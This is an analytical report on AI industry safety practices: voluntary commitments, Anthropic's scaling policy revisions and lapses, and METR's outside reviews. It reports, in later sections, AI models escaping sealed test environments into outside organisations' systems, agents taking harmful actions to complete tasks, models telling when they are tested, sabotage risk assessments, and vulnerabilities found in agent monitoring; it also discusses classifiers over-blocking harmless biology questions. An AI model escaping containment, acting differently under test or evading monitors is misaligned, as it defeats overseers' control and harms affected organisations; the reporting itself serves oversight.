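In July 2023, two months before the RSP, seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence on each in documents that the sixteen companies had published by the end of 2024. They ignored leaks and news reports, so each company largely controlled its own score. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed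 on about three quarters of the 480 answers. The whole research group settled the rest.

OpenAI satisfied 25 items, Anthropic 24, Google 23, Microsoft 22, and Meta and Amazon 20 each. The average company satisfied 16, and Apple satisfied only 4. The study did not cover xAI.

These scores are much higher than those for the frameworks because the test was easier. A company could earn a point with one adequate public document, and Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even if the company contradicted them elsewhere. Both studies ranked OpenAI and Anthropic in the top two places, with nearly equal scores. On paper, OpenAI has matched Anthropic about as closely as either study can measure, and the rest of the industry has not.

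How much the researchers could check varied greatly from item to item:

- **Published reports.** Anyone can see whether a company describes its models' capabilities, and all sixteen did. Wang and colleagues note that the market clearly encourages this.
- **Watermarks.** Companies promised ways to identify AI-made sound and images, and scored 92% on average. But half of them made no models of that kind and so had nothing to do.
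- **Rewards for reporting flaws.** A company has every reason to publicise such a scheme, since it works only if people know about it. Even so, half the companies scored zero.
- **Protection of model weights.** The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run a copy. Eleven companies scored zero, and only Anthropic showed that it had a programme to detect threats from insiders.
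- **Sharing information with government.** Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned this point, through agreements that gave a US government institute access to their models.

The paper gives the average score for weight security as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure fits the eleven zeros and three top scores of two thirds.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate evidence, and a company with excellent security might have good reasons not to describe it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and the White House set up no system to monitor the others. A company could also earn a point for security by describing a protection, whether or not it works. The study is therefore least informative about practices that outsiders can't see, which are the ones a race to the top would most need checked.

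### Practices that competitors copied, and some they did not

The clearest case of a competitor quickly matching Anthropic came in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators to verify that it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished models. He also called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Altman pledged on 12 September, the day the essay appeared, that OpenAI would match the commitment.

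OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise immediately and part of the practice two months later. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had yet delivered the full access it pledged.

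Anthropic may not deserve all the credit for that part. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that researchers from METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, had examined OpenAI's internal monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August, a month before Amodei's essay. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quoted OpenAI's announcement, which linked its new programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement between leading AI companies and the US government. Mowshowitz noticed that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge. Anthropic's most plausible influence was on how much access people expected OpenAI to give evaluators.

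The response to Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons has been less encouraging. Since mid-2025 the company has used classifiers, programs that detect and block model output related to such weapons. Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.'s Direst Risks* (2026) reported that classifiers account for nearly 5% of the cost of running some models for users, and that Amodei urged other companies to take similar steps.

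Anthropic also loses customers because of the classifiers, which must block many harmless answers to let almost no dangerous ones through. In his October 2026 reply to Calvin, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei wrote that biologists joke about how restrictive the classifiers are and that competitors sometimes advertise their own models as more permissive. In June 2026, an anonymous biologist argued in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* that rules as strict as those on Anthropic's model Fable 5 at its release would block questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The post is one person's polemic, but it supports Amodei's description of the complaints.

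Market pressure discourages companies from blocking biology questions, because biologists notice every blocked question, while the safeguard mostly protects people they don't know. The pressure is greater because the blocking is so visible that a competitor's salesperson can demonstrate the difference in a minute.

Amodei's account still doesn't prove that competitors are less safe, because a competitor with a more accurate classifier could block fewer harmless questions and just as many dangerous ones. Outsiders can compare how often models refuse ordinary biology questions, but finding out how much dangerous help gets through takes expertise and a willingness to ask for such help. The frameworks don't show which companies are safer either, because Stelling and colleagues found no company that set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum share of attacks that may succeed.

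Anthropic's decision to delay releasing its Mythos models is even harder for a competitor to copy. During the delay, Anthropic offered the models only to a limited set of partners for defence against hacking, and Amodei says many companies used the time to secure their systems. Those companies benefited whether or not they were Anthropic's customers, while Anthropic bore the cost. Amodei names no competitor that did the same in his account of the delay.

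Amodei says that another practice has not spread. As far as he knows, Anthropic was the first frontier company to stop selling its services to companies under Chinese control, including those operating through other countries, and is still the only one. Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI was dropping its support for limits on chip exports to China while Anthropic continued to argue for them. Not everyone would call these safety practices, but Amodei lists them among the sacrifices Anthropic made for safety.

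It's too early to say whether competitors will match Anthropic's latest step. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January, to strengthen its safeguards. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, issued a statement a few hours later proposing flexible limits on how far an AI system's intelligence could exceed that of humans. The statement addressed the same subject, but proposing future limits is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying training by six weeks.

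Competitors sometimes lead, as OpenAI did in November 2026 when it published figures on how its models' perplexity had improved over the years. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so its decline gives outsiders some idea of how fast the underlying technology is advancing. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that OpenAI asked other companies to publish the same data and suggested using it to help control the pace of development. By Amodei's standard that it does not matter who starts, this supports the case for a race to the top, though it gives less support to the idea that Anthropic needs to be in front.

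### Clauses that let safeguards fall

Competitors can also lower one another's standards, because several frameworks let a company consider rivals' weaker safeguards when it sets its own. Anthropic's May 2025 framework stated that if another developer built a dangerous model without equivalent protections, the extra risk from Anthropic's model "would be small" and the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Stelling and colleagues found a similar clause in OpenAI's framework. Google DeepMind added one in version 3.0, which lets it justify a release by comparing the added risk with the risk competitors have already created. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a dangerous ability that other models already have may not count.

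There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If anyone can get dangerous help from one company's model, strict rules on another's prevent little harm and may send customers to the less careful company. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, has also argued that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage when competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

Small additions to risk accumulate. If each company considers it acceptable to add 10% to the existing risk, each measures its 10% from the level the previous one left. After five such decisions, the total risk is 1.1⁵, or about 1.6, times what it was, although every company can truthfully say that it added only a little. The figures are invented, but the problem arises with any standard that moves with competitors' behaviour.

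A clause of this kind reverses the race to the top, because it lets the least careful company lower the leader's standards. Anthropic's framework contained such a clause while the company was presenting the framework as an example to follow.

### Would the frameworks have appeared anyway?

Anthropic published first, but that alone doesn't show that it caused the others to act. Governments were asking for similar things at the time. The White House commitments already included testing models for biological, chemical and hacking dangers, protecting weights and reporting publicly on safety. They did not include the RSP's if-then structure, so they can explain why companies test and report, but not why so many chose to write thresholds.

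The government's deadline better explains why Meta and xAI published their frameworks. Both did so in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, after not responding to Anthropic's example for well over a year. There is no obvious reason why pressure from customers and recruits would have moved two very different companies in the same month. Google DeepMind is a less certain case because it published its framework only days before the Seoul summit. OpenAI is the best case for direct influence because it published three months after Anthropic, before any government had set a deadline for frameworks. But OpenAI may already have been working on its framework when Anthropic published.

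The companies also listen to the same people. METR, then called ARC Evals, was promoting responsible scaling policies the same month Anthropic published the first one. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and it has since issued guidance on putting frameworks into practice. The forum's six members had the six highest scores in the White House study, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Membership may have helped them, or the largest developers may have had more staff to write documents and more reason to join. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so the two companies began with many of the same ideas.

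Shared details are better evidence of copying than dates. Two companies that face the same danger may both decide to test for it, but they are unlikely to choose the same unusual schedule or phrase by accident. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic name and structure their thresholds differently, which suggests that they shared at most a general idea. The closest resemblances are with smaller companies. Naver, a South Korean internet company, promises to test its models every three months or whenever their performance has grown sixfold, a combination of time and growth limits close to Anthropic's. G42 says that it will "solicit external expert advice for capability and safeguards assessments", and Anthropic's policy uses almost the same words, though an adviser may have carried the wording from one company to the other. If these companies did copy Anthropic, its example most affected the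 written policies of firms that hardly compete with it.

Anthropic can answer that government action was part of the plan. Amodei always hoped that the RSP would inspire regulation, and it is plausible that the governments in Seoul asked for frameworks because two leading companies had shown that companies could write them. California's law now fines large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei wrote that Anthropic played a key part in passing that law and argued for a stronger version. If he is right, Anthropic influenced even the companies that ignored its example, but through legislation rather than the market-like forces that make the theory distinctive. Once the law applies, a new framework from a large developer is no longer evidence that the developer chose to match Anthropic voluntarily.

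The most likely account is that Anthropic provided an early model and probably sped up OpenAI's framework, and that governments then got companies that had not followed Anthropic's example to adopt frameworks too. This remains a judgement, because nobody can know what would have happened if Anthropic had never published the RSP.

### The companies that do not follow

Competition makes some AI products better. When a model is unreliable or tries to deceive its users, customers complain, and the developer hurries to fix it before they leave. Once one company finds a solution, others come under pressure to find one too. This doesn't guarantee that every developer will become safe enough, because a race to the top rewards companies that improve but cannot stop a company that chooses not to take part.

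This matters because, as Amodei told Fridman, a careless minority can still harm everyone. If each of six frontier developers independently has a 90% chance of adopting some vital safeguard, the chance that all six adopt it is about 53% (0.9^6). Average adoption would be high, but nearly half the time at least one developer would lack the safeguard. Speed matters for the same reason. In the 17 months before Meta published a framework, it released its Llama 3 models for anyone to download. Those models caused no known catastrophe, but a similar delay could be too long with more dangerous ones. On this view, a race to the top needs a legal minimum that also applies to the slowest company.

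Amodei agrees about the law but disagrees with the sceptics about how much the race to the top achieves in the meantime, which he measures against a different baseline. The aim in his November essay is to reduce the total risk from AI below what it would be if Anthropic did not exist, so a safeguard that three more companies adopt is a gain even if two others refuse it. He cites his experience of hiring, writing that almost every time a few recruits have told other companies they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, those companies have become much more interested in it.

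This is the best reply available to Anthropic because it describes a mechanism that published frameworks would not reveal. But a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it, and Amodei does not name the practices or the companies. Mowshowitz worries that candidates who want a job at Anthropic may praise a practice because they think the company wants to hear it, which would mislead competitors about what recruits value. The baseline is also incomplete unless it includes how much Anthropic's presence speeds up the race. Anthropic could make the hiring claim much easier to test by publishing which practices its recruits named, when they named them, and what the companies they turned down did next.

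## Has Anthropic kept its own commitments, and who noticed when it did not?

As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic has followed most of its published safety commitments, but it has missed some and rewritten others. Who can notice a departure depends on its kind, so it helps to separate three kinds that critics often group together as broken promises. A company breaks a commitment if it acts against a promise that is still in force. It revises a commitment openly if it changes the text and tells readers what it removed, and quietly if it leaves readers to find the difference.

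If a company revises a commitment without announcing it, the public finds out only if an outsider compares the old text with the new. Whether outsiders can detect a broken commitment depends largely on where the evidence is. Anyone can see that a company has missed a deadline for publishing a report, but evidence of a late or badly run test exists only in the company's own records.

### Lapses that Anthropic reported itself

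When Anthropic replaced the first version of the RSP in October 2024, it reviewed its compliance with the old one and listed four shortfalls. It had promised to test its models every three months but finished the latest round three days late. It replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for measuring how well a model works on its own, although on one reading it should have changed the policy first. Some tests left out basic ways of getting the best from a model, such as letting it write out its reasoning, so they may have made the model look weaker than it was. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for, a sixfold increase in scale between the tested model and the threshold.

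Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. That is easy to accept for the three-day delay but harder to assess for the weak tests, because an outsider would need the results to know how much the tests had understated the model's capabilities. No outsider could have found any of the four lapses, so Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing them.

The same update relaxed several of the rules that Anthropic had missed. Anthropic explained in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it had extended the testing interval from three months to six because the shorter interval forced its teams to rush, and that it had dropped the sixfold margin because nobody could yet calculate such margins with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, but it is easier for a company to admit that it missed a rule when it is also removing that rule.

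### Promises that changed between versions

The 2023 policy committed Anthropic to plan for a pause by managing its finances so that it could afford to stop training a model, or hold back a finished one, if safety required it. Later versions don't contain this commitment. In its changelog entry for October 2024, Anthropic described eleven changes that it called the most notable, and this removal was not among them. A critic pointed out the omission about a year later. Anthropic still promised at that point to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, but pausing costs a company more if it has not prepared.

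Anthropic also promised in 2023 to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. This would have kept it from writing the rules for a dangerous model while it was already building one. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections. A freelance journalist reported the same day that the fourth level was still undefined and that Anthropic seemed to have abandoned the promise. A spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was outdated. The company later added that its current policy did describe the capabilities that would call for fourth-level protection. The original promise had also covered the tests for detecting when a model was getting close to those capabilities.

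Anthropic had disclosed this change, but not prominently. It wrote in its March 2025 changelog that it had decided "not to maintain" the commitment because dangerous capabilities do not fall into neat levels. It left this out of the shorter summary on its website. Critics who compared the versions say that Anthropic had already dropped the commitment by October 2024, five months before acknowledging it, and that the only person to point this out publicly was an outside reader in a forum comment. Anthropic could argue that it did not break the old commitment, because it gave Opus 4 the stronger protections as a precaution, without having concluded that the model needed them.

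About a week before that release, Anthropic narrowed its third-level security standard, which describes the thieves it must be able to stop from stealing a model. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. From 14 May 2025, it excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the danger from biological weapons would come from many people using a model without its safeguards, and that a jailbreak was more likely to lead to this than theft by one of the few employees able to carry it out. For models that could automate AI research, it feared sabotage by the model itself, which requires no theft.

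The company announced this change on the day it took effect, but described it as a minor revision to a footnote. Critics were discussing it about a week later, and one safety researcher who had worked with Anthropic thought it might be a significant reduction in security. The reasoning behind the change may be sound, but Anthropic made it just before releasing the first model that had to meet the standard, and outsiders could not tell whether the company would have failed the old version. Holden Karnofsky, who advised Anthropic on the RSP, later wrote that employees had disagreed about what the standard meant. Some believed it required protection against skilled technical staff with authorised access to the models, a goal he considered unrealistic in the time available.

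### Promises outside the policy

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body to hold the company accountable, partly by choosing some of its directors. In May 2024, TIME reported, citing Anthropic's general counsel and its incorporation documents, that the Trust would appoint three of five directors by November. In May 2025, the journalist who wrote about the missing safety level noticed that Anthropic's website listed only four directors. Anyone could have checked this commitment on the website, but the shortfall took six months to attract attention. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings has since joined the board as a Trust appointee.

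Another dispute is over whether Anthropic promised not to release models more capable than its competitors'. Several people who spoke with Amodei in the company's early years, including an early investor, came away believing that it wouldn't release such models. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said advanced the frontier. Some employees replied that holding back had been a priority at the time but never a policy. Because nobody can produce a written promise, outsiders can't settle whether Anthropic broke a promise, changed its mind or never promised anything.

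### What version 3 replaced

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The company had originally committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next safety level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the old rule as a binary trigger and the new approach as a set of more flexible responses.

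Anthropic now keeps one list of the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever other companies do, and another of the measures it thinks the whole industry would have to take to keep the risk of catastrophe low. It says of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The lists differ most for the most dangerous models. If a model could help a well-funded team of experts make a weapon far deadlier than COVID-19, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that even attackers with ample money and staff are unlikely to steal the model or reliably get around its safeguards. Anthropic itself plans to keep protections at least as strong as its current third-level ones, extend them to more kinds of request, and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to such weapons.

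Anthropic sets further goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public targets that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. By April, it had met two of them by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Launching projects is an easy target, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

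### Risk reports and outside review

Risk reports give outsiders more new information than any other part of version 3. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal models that pose significant additional risks. In each report, it must describe the dangers it considered, its evidence, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It must also mention any noteworthy case in which its safeguards fell short of its previous description. Critics therefore have a regular place to look for lapses, although Anthropic decides which ones are noteworthy. METR later disputed the August 2026 report.

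The old framework let competitors' behaviour lower the standard, and one rule addresses this weakness. Anthropic may still justify a decision by arguing that its models add little to the risk that other companies already create. If it relies heavily on that argument, the board and the Trust must approve the report, whereas normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The company must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public.

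Version 3 requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. Anthropic defined a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. Anthropic then gives the reviewer a nearly complete copy and asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

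Both conditions depend on the judgement of people at Anthropic or on its governing bodies. When Anthropic (2026) announced the policy, it acknowledged that none of its models yet required a review and said it was already running trials. Karnofsky said the requirement triggers late because a reviewer sees sensitive material and speaks with the authority of having been chosen, and a company that thinks the review unfair can't easily argue back without revealing secrets. He conceded that the requirement should ideally begin somewhat earlier.

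Anthropic had amended version 3 four times by July. In April, it strengthened the check by giving the Trust the power to request a review and to approve the choice of reviewers. Originally, all staff with regular security clearance would see the full risk reports, and Anthropic had pointed out that they could object if the public version hid too much. The July 2026 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* instead guarantees the full text to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted one to the rest. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of the material and the company's growth. It announced the change openly, but fewer people may now be able to compare what Anthropic knows with what it publishes.

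### When Anthropic must still slow down

Version 3 still requires Anthropic to delay in some circumstances, and Axios drew attention to the main remaining commitment. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

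The size of Anthropic's lead therefore limits how long it must delay. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead and needs six months to complete its safety case. It must hold back at first, but its competitors keep working, and at some point within those four months its lead stops being significant. Anthropic may then proceed with the safety case unfinished. The policy gives no figure for a significant lead. An outsider judging the lead would have to know what Anthropic has built and what its competitors have built but not released.

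Another commitment applies if every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument for its safety. Anthropic must then match or exceed those companies' precautions, and delay until it does. This duty no longer applies if even one of those competitors is careless or secretive. If Anthropic also has no significant lead, the policy requires no delay, and competition between frontier developers will often meet both conditions.

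Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to catch up if a competitor introduces a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost. This applies the race to the top to Anthropic itself, but Anthropic does not have to delay a model while it catches up.

In June 2026, Anthropic offered to slow down if other developers verifiably did the same. The offer was a reasonable answer to the assurance problem, but it was hard to test. No inspector at the time could have confirmed that every frontier developer had slowed, so the condition could not be met and Anthropic could not have broken its promise. Anthropic gave better evidence of its intentions in November, when it postponed its next main training run before its rivals had announced any delay.

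### The arguments over version 3

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", Futurism reported. He said that with AI advancing so fast, it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy itself contains a fuller version of the argument. If careful developers stop and careless ones continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

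Anthropic also said in its announcement that it had hoped evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act. In practice, it could not tell whether its models had crossed one. They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Some of the later safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve, and Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that full protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

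Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3 and had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, defended the change on the day it took effect. He argued that a goal motivates a company if it is ambitious but achievable. He said Anthropic's target of making its models resist requests for help with biological weapons had drawn many departments into work they would otherwise have neglected. But the fourth-level goals, in his view, were so remote that they led to either desperate gambles or ordinary incremental work. He also thought a company that paused alone, before it could prove the danger to others, would look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit.

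Karnofsky expected the risk reports to be more candid once the policy no longer forced a pause or slowdown when a model was found to have crossed one of the highest thresholds. Such a pause or slowdown could have badly damaged the company. He wrote that he felt enormous pressure under the old policy to find that the models fell short of those thresholds, although he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

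This is a good reason to doubt the old design. It is also evidence from inside the company that the people judging whether models had reached the thresholds had a strong interest in the answer, and outsiders had been asked to trust their judgment. Version 3 reduces that interest, but some remains because judging a model highly capable can still trigger an outside review and, if Anthropic is far enough ahead, a delay.

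Anthropic has since revised the definition of that threshold twice. In July, it decided that a model does not cross the threshold if the overall pace of AI progress stays constant, even if the pace would have been much slower without AI tools. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its former speed without AI tools, but those tools kept it at full speed, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, even though AI would account for half of all progress. Anthropic argued that the threshold should capture runaway acceleration, which this case would not show. The definition is defensible, and Anthropic announced it openly, but it narrows the circumstances in which Anthropic must let outsiders in.

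Critics object to version 3 on two grounds. The first is that some feel misled. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP would bind the company even when it was tempted to back out, and that people who predicted Anthropic would loosen the policy were dismissed. Karnofsky had already addressed this complaint. He said the policy had always allowed for revision, including when competitors made no similar commitments, but he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. By the definitions above, Anthropic openly revised its written promise, but whether it also broke a spoken one depends on what was said in private conversations.

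The other objection concerns the race to the top itself. A safety leader can raise its competitors' standards only by holding one they have not yet adopted. Anthropic now promises to delay only if it is well ahead or its competitors are already careful. The commitment lapses when a competitor is both close and careless, and so most in need of a good example. Axios quoted Tegmark as saying that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives" and that Anthropic was the most striking case because it had talked the most about safety.

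Karnofsky has come to think that companies adopt similar policies, committed employees at some of them then do good work, and the others feel pressure to match the visible results. In his view, the written promises themselves never created that pressure, and he did not believe that any frontier company would have paused for long because of such a policy. Most competitors' frameworks support his view, since few include a commitment as strict as the promise to pause that Anthropic gave up.

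Anthropic's conduct also partly supports him. It delayed the Mythos models because of their hacking abilities, which version 3 did not require, since hacking is not among its four thresholds. In April, Anthropic also amended the text to make clear that it remains free to pause when the policy does not require it. But competitors and governments cannot plan around optional restraint, and critics cannot accuse a company of breaking a promise it never made. The more Anthropic's example depends on voluntary acts, the more outsiders need to know why the company chose them.

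### The July 2026 disclosures

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. The models should have been in a sealed environment. According to Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that helps test its models, had left the models connected to the internet.

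Anthropic found the incidents because of an accident at OpenAI. *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported that Anthropic began checking its own models after OpenAI agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July without naming the culprit, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later. Anthropic then quickly searched its records and published what it found, within about nine days. But the three incidents dated back as far as April, and two of the three organisations had not known about them until Anthropic told them, so they could not have raised the alarm.

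On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident that its search had missed, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reported that the incident happened in January and that the company found it in August, after realising that its review of 141,006 test sessions had left out a set of sessions. Anthropic identified two recurring problems: the models discounted evidence that they were on the live internet, and they were willing to take potentially harmful actions to complete a task.

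Anthropic called the first three incidents an "operational failure", which is a more accurate description than a broken promise. But they are relevant to a goal in its February roadmap, which was to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people or models. Anthropic had the records of these tests but did not notice the incidents until a competitor's accident prompted a search. The company also later walked back a letter it had sent to Congress. Lawmakers had no independent account to check the company's first account against.

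### Who found the lapses

The table covers the cases where outsiders can compare Anthropic's conduct with a stated commitment or a clear duty of care. It leaves out the disputed assurance about staying behind the frontier, as well as complaints about lobbying and strategy, such as the leaked draft bill and much of Calvin's list.

| Commitment | What happened | Who brought it to light | Delay | What followed |
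|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test models on a set schedule and in set ways | Four shortfalls, including tests three days late | Anthropic, October 2024 | Up to 13 months | Anthropic relaxed several of the rules |
| Prepare financially for a pause | Missing from later versions | A critic, late 2025 | About a year | Anthropic dropped the pause promise itself in 2026 |
| Define the fourth safety level before reaching the third | Gone by October 2024, according to critics | An outside reader, then a journalist in May 2025 | Up to seven months | Anthropic called the old policy outdated |
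| Let the Trust appoint three of five directors by November 2024 | Only four directors in all by May 2025 | A journalist, May 2025 | Six months | Hastings joined as a Trust appointee |
| Secure models against most insiders | Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders in May 2025 | Anthropic, in its changelog | None | Critics objected |
| Pause if safeguards are inadequate | Anthropic replaced the promise in February 2026 | Anthropic | None | Risk reports and conditional commitments |
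| Keep models under control during tests | Models entered three organisations from April 2026 | Anthropic, after OpenAI's accident | About three months | Anthropic told the organisations and the public |
| Keep models under control during tests | A fourth incident, in January 2026 | Anthropic, on a second look in August | About seven months | Anthropic engaged METR to investigate |

Anthropic first revealed five of the eight cases, though two of those five began with OpenAI's accident. Critics, readers and journalists working from public material found the other three, and none of the eight was found by an outside reviewer with inside access.

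There are too few cases to support a percentage, and the count depends on how they are classified. Everything that outsiders found was already on a public page, in an old policy or a list of directors. Every lapse in Anthropic's internal records became public because the company reported it. The table therefore contains no example of an outsider catching a hidden lapse, and it can't include lapses that nobody has found or that Anthropic has kept to itself. A company might report many lapses because it is unusually honest or because it has had many to report.

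The fourth incident shows that a well-meaning company can overlook a serious lapse for months, even when it is looking. Anthropic had set up a large review to find exactly this kind of event, and the review still missed one of the four incidents now known. This doesn't mean that Anthropic generally misses a quarter of its lapses.

Contracts can also hide lapses. In July 2024, Habryka revealed that some of Anthropic's severance agreements forbade departing staff to criticise the company or to mention that they had agreed not to. A co-founder replied that Anthropic had already begun removing these terms and would not enforce them. Anthropic later promised not to use such contracts.

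Version 3 gives employees an anonymous way to report violations. Anthropic must promptly tell its board about any confirmed violation that poses a material safety risk, but telling the public is optional. About once a year, it must also hire an outside firm to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The firm should notice a test that ran three days late, but the policy does not require it to judge the test's quality.

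METR's investigation has a wider scope. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reported that the initial agreement ran for eight weeks and that both sides could agree to extend it. Anthropic promised METR access to test transcripts from outside the period of the known incidents and gave its employees permission to share confidential information. METR could therefore look for incidents that Anthropic had not found.

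## What have outside reviewers found inside Anthropic?

Since 2025, METR, the nonprofit that Anthropic engaged to investigate its security incidents, has reviewed the company's risk assessments with access to internal evidence. It has repeatedly agreed that Anthropic's models posed little risk of catastrophe. It has also found faults in how Anthropic argued for that conclusion, and in November 2026 it disputed the company's public claims about the speed of its progress.

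### The sabotage reviews

METR's first review concerned sabotage, meaning that a model acts on its own, perhaps secretly, in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. For example, a model that helps with safety research could tamper with the results. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that this risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for duties that its Responsible Scaling Policy might later impose. It published the report with two reviews, one by other employees and one by METR, titled *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what was withheld from the public. Both sets of reviewers accepted the conclusion but questioned parts of the argument and the evidence.

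In March 2026, METR (2026) published two reviews of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. One covered the 11 February version, and the other covered a revision that METR received on 3 March and expected Anthropic to publish in similar form. METR again accepted that the risk was low and asked for deeper analysis. One of its concerns was that models can sometimes tell when someone is testing them, in which case good behaviour in a test may not predict good behaviour elsewhere.

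METR supplemented Anthropic's evidence with its own measurements of how long a task Opus 4.6 could complete and with early results from tests METR had not yet released. A reviewer with its own tests can notice when a company's results look wrong, which someone who only reads the company's files may miss.

METR made a more practical check the same month. According to METR's *Updates*, a staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A company may not know how its monitoring can be bypassed, even if it describes that monitoring accurately. The public could not have found these vulnerabilities without access to the systems.

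### A sound conclusion on weak evidence

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. The worry is that AI systems able to do AI research might produce much more capable successors before anyone has prepared safeguards for them.

METR agreed with this conclusion in a review published on 8 May, but found that Anthropic had not adequately supported it. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

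Much of the criticism was about a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options, and unhelpfully framed questions. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

A small survey can miss a minority view. Suppose a company asks fifteen randomly chosen researchers whether a model could do their job, and all fifteen say no. Even if 18% of its researchers would have said yes, a group of fifteen would include none of them about one time in twenty (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05). If one of the fifteen didn't answer, the company has only fourteen negative answers, and the missing person might have disagreed. Anthropic's mistake was small, but it made the result look more reassuring, and readers of the published summary couldn't check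 it against the individual answers.

METR also objected to the logic of the argument, because Anthropic had considered whether a model could fully automate research but not whether AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. That possibility became the main subject of METR's work in the autumn.

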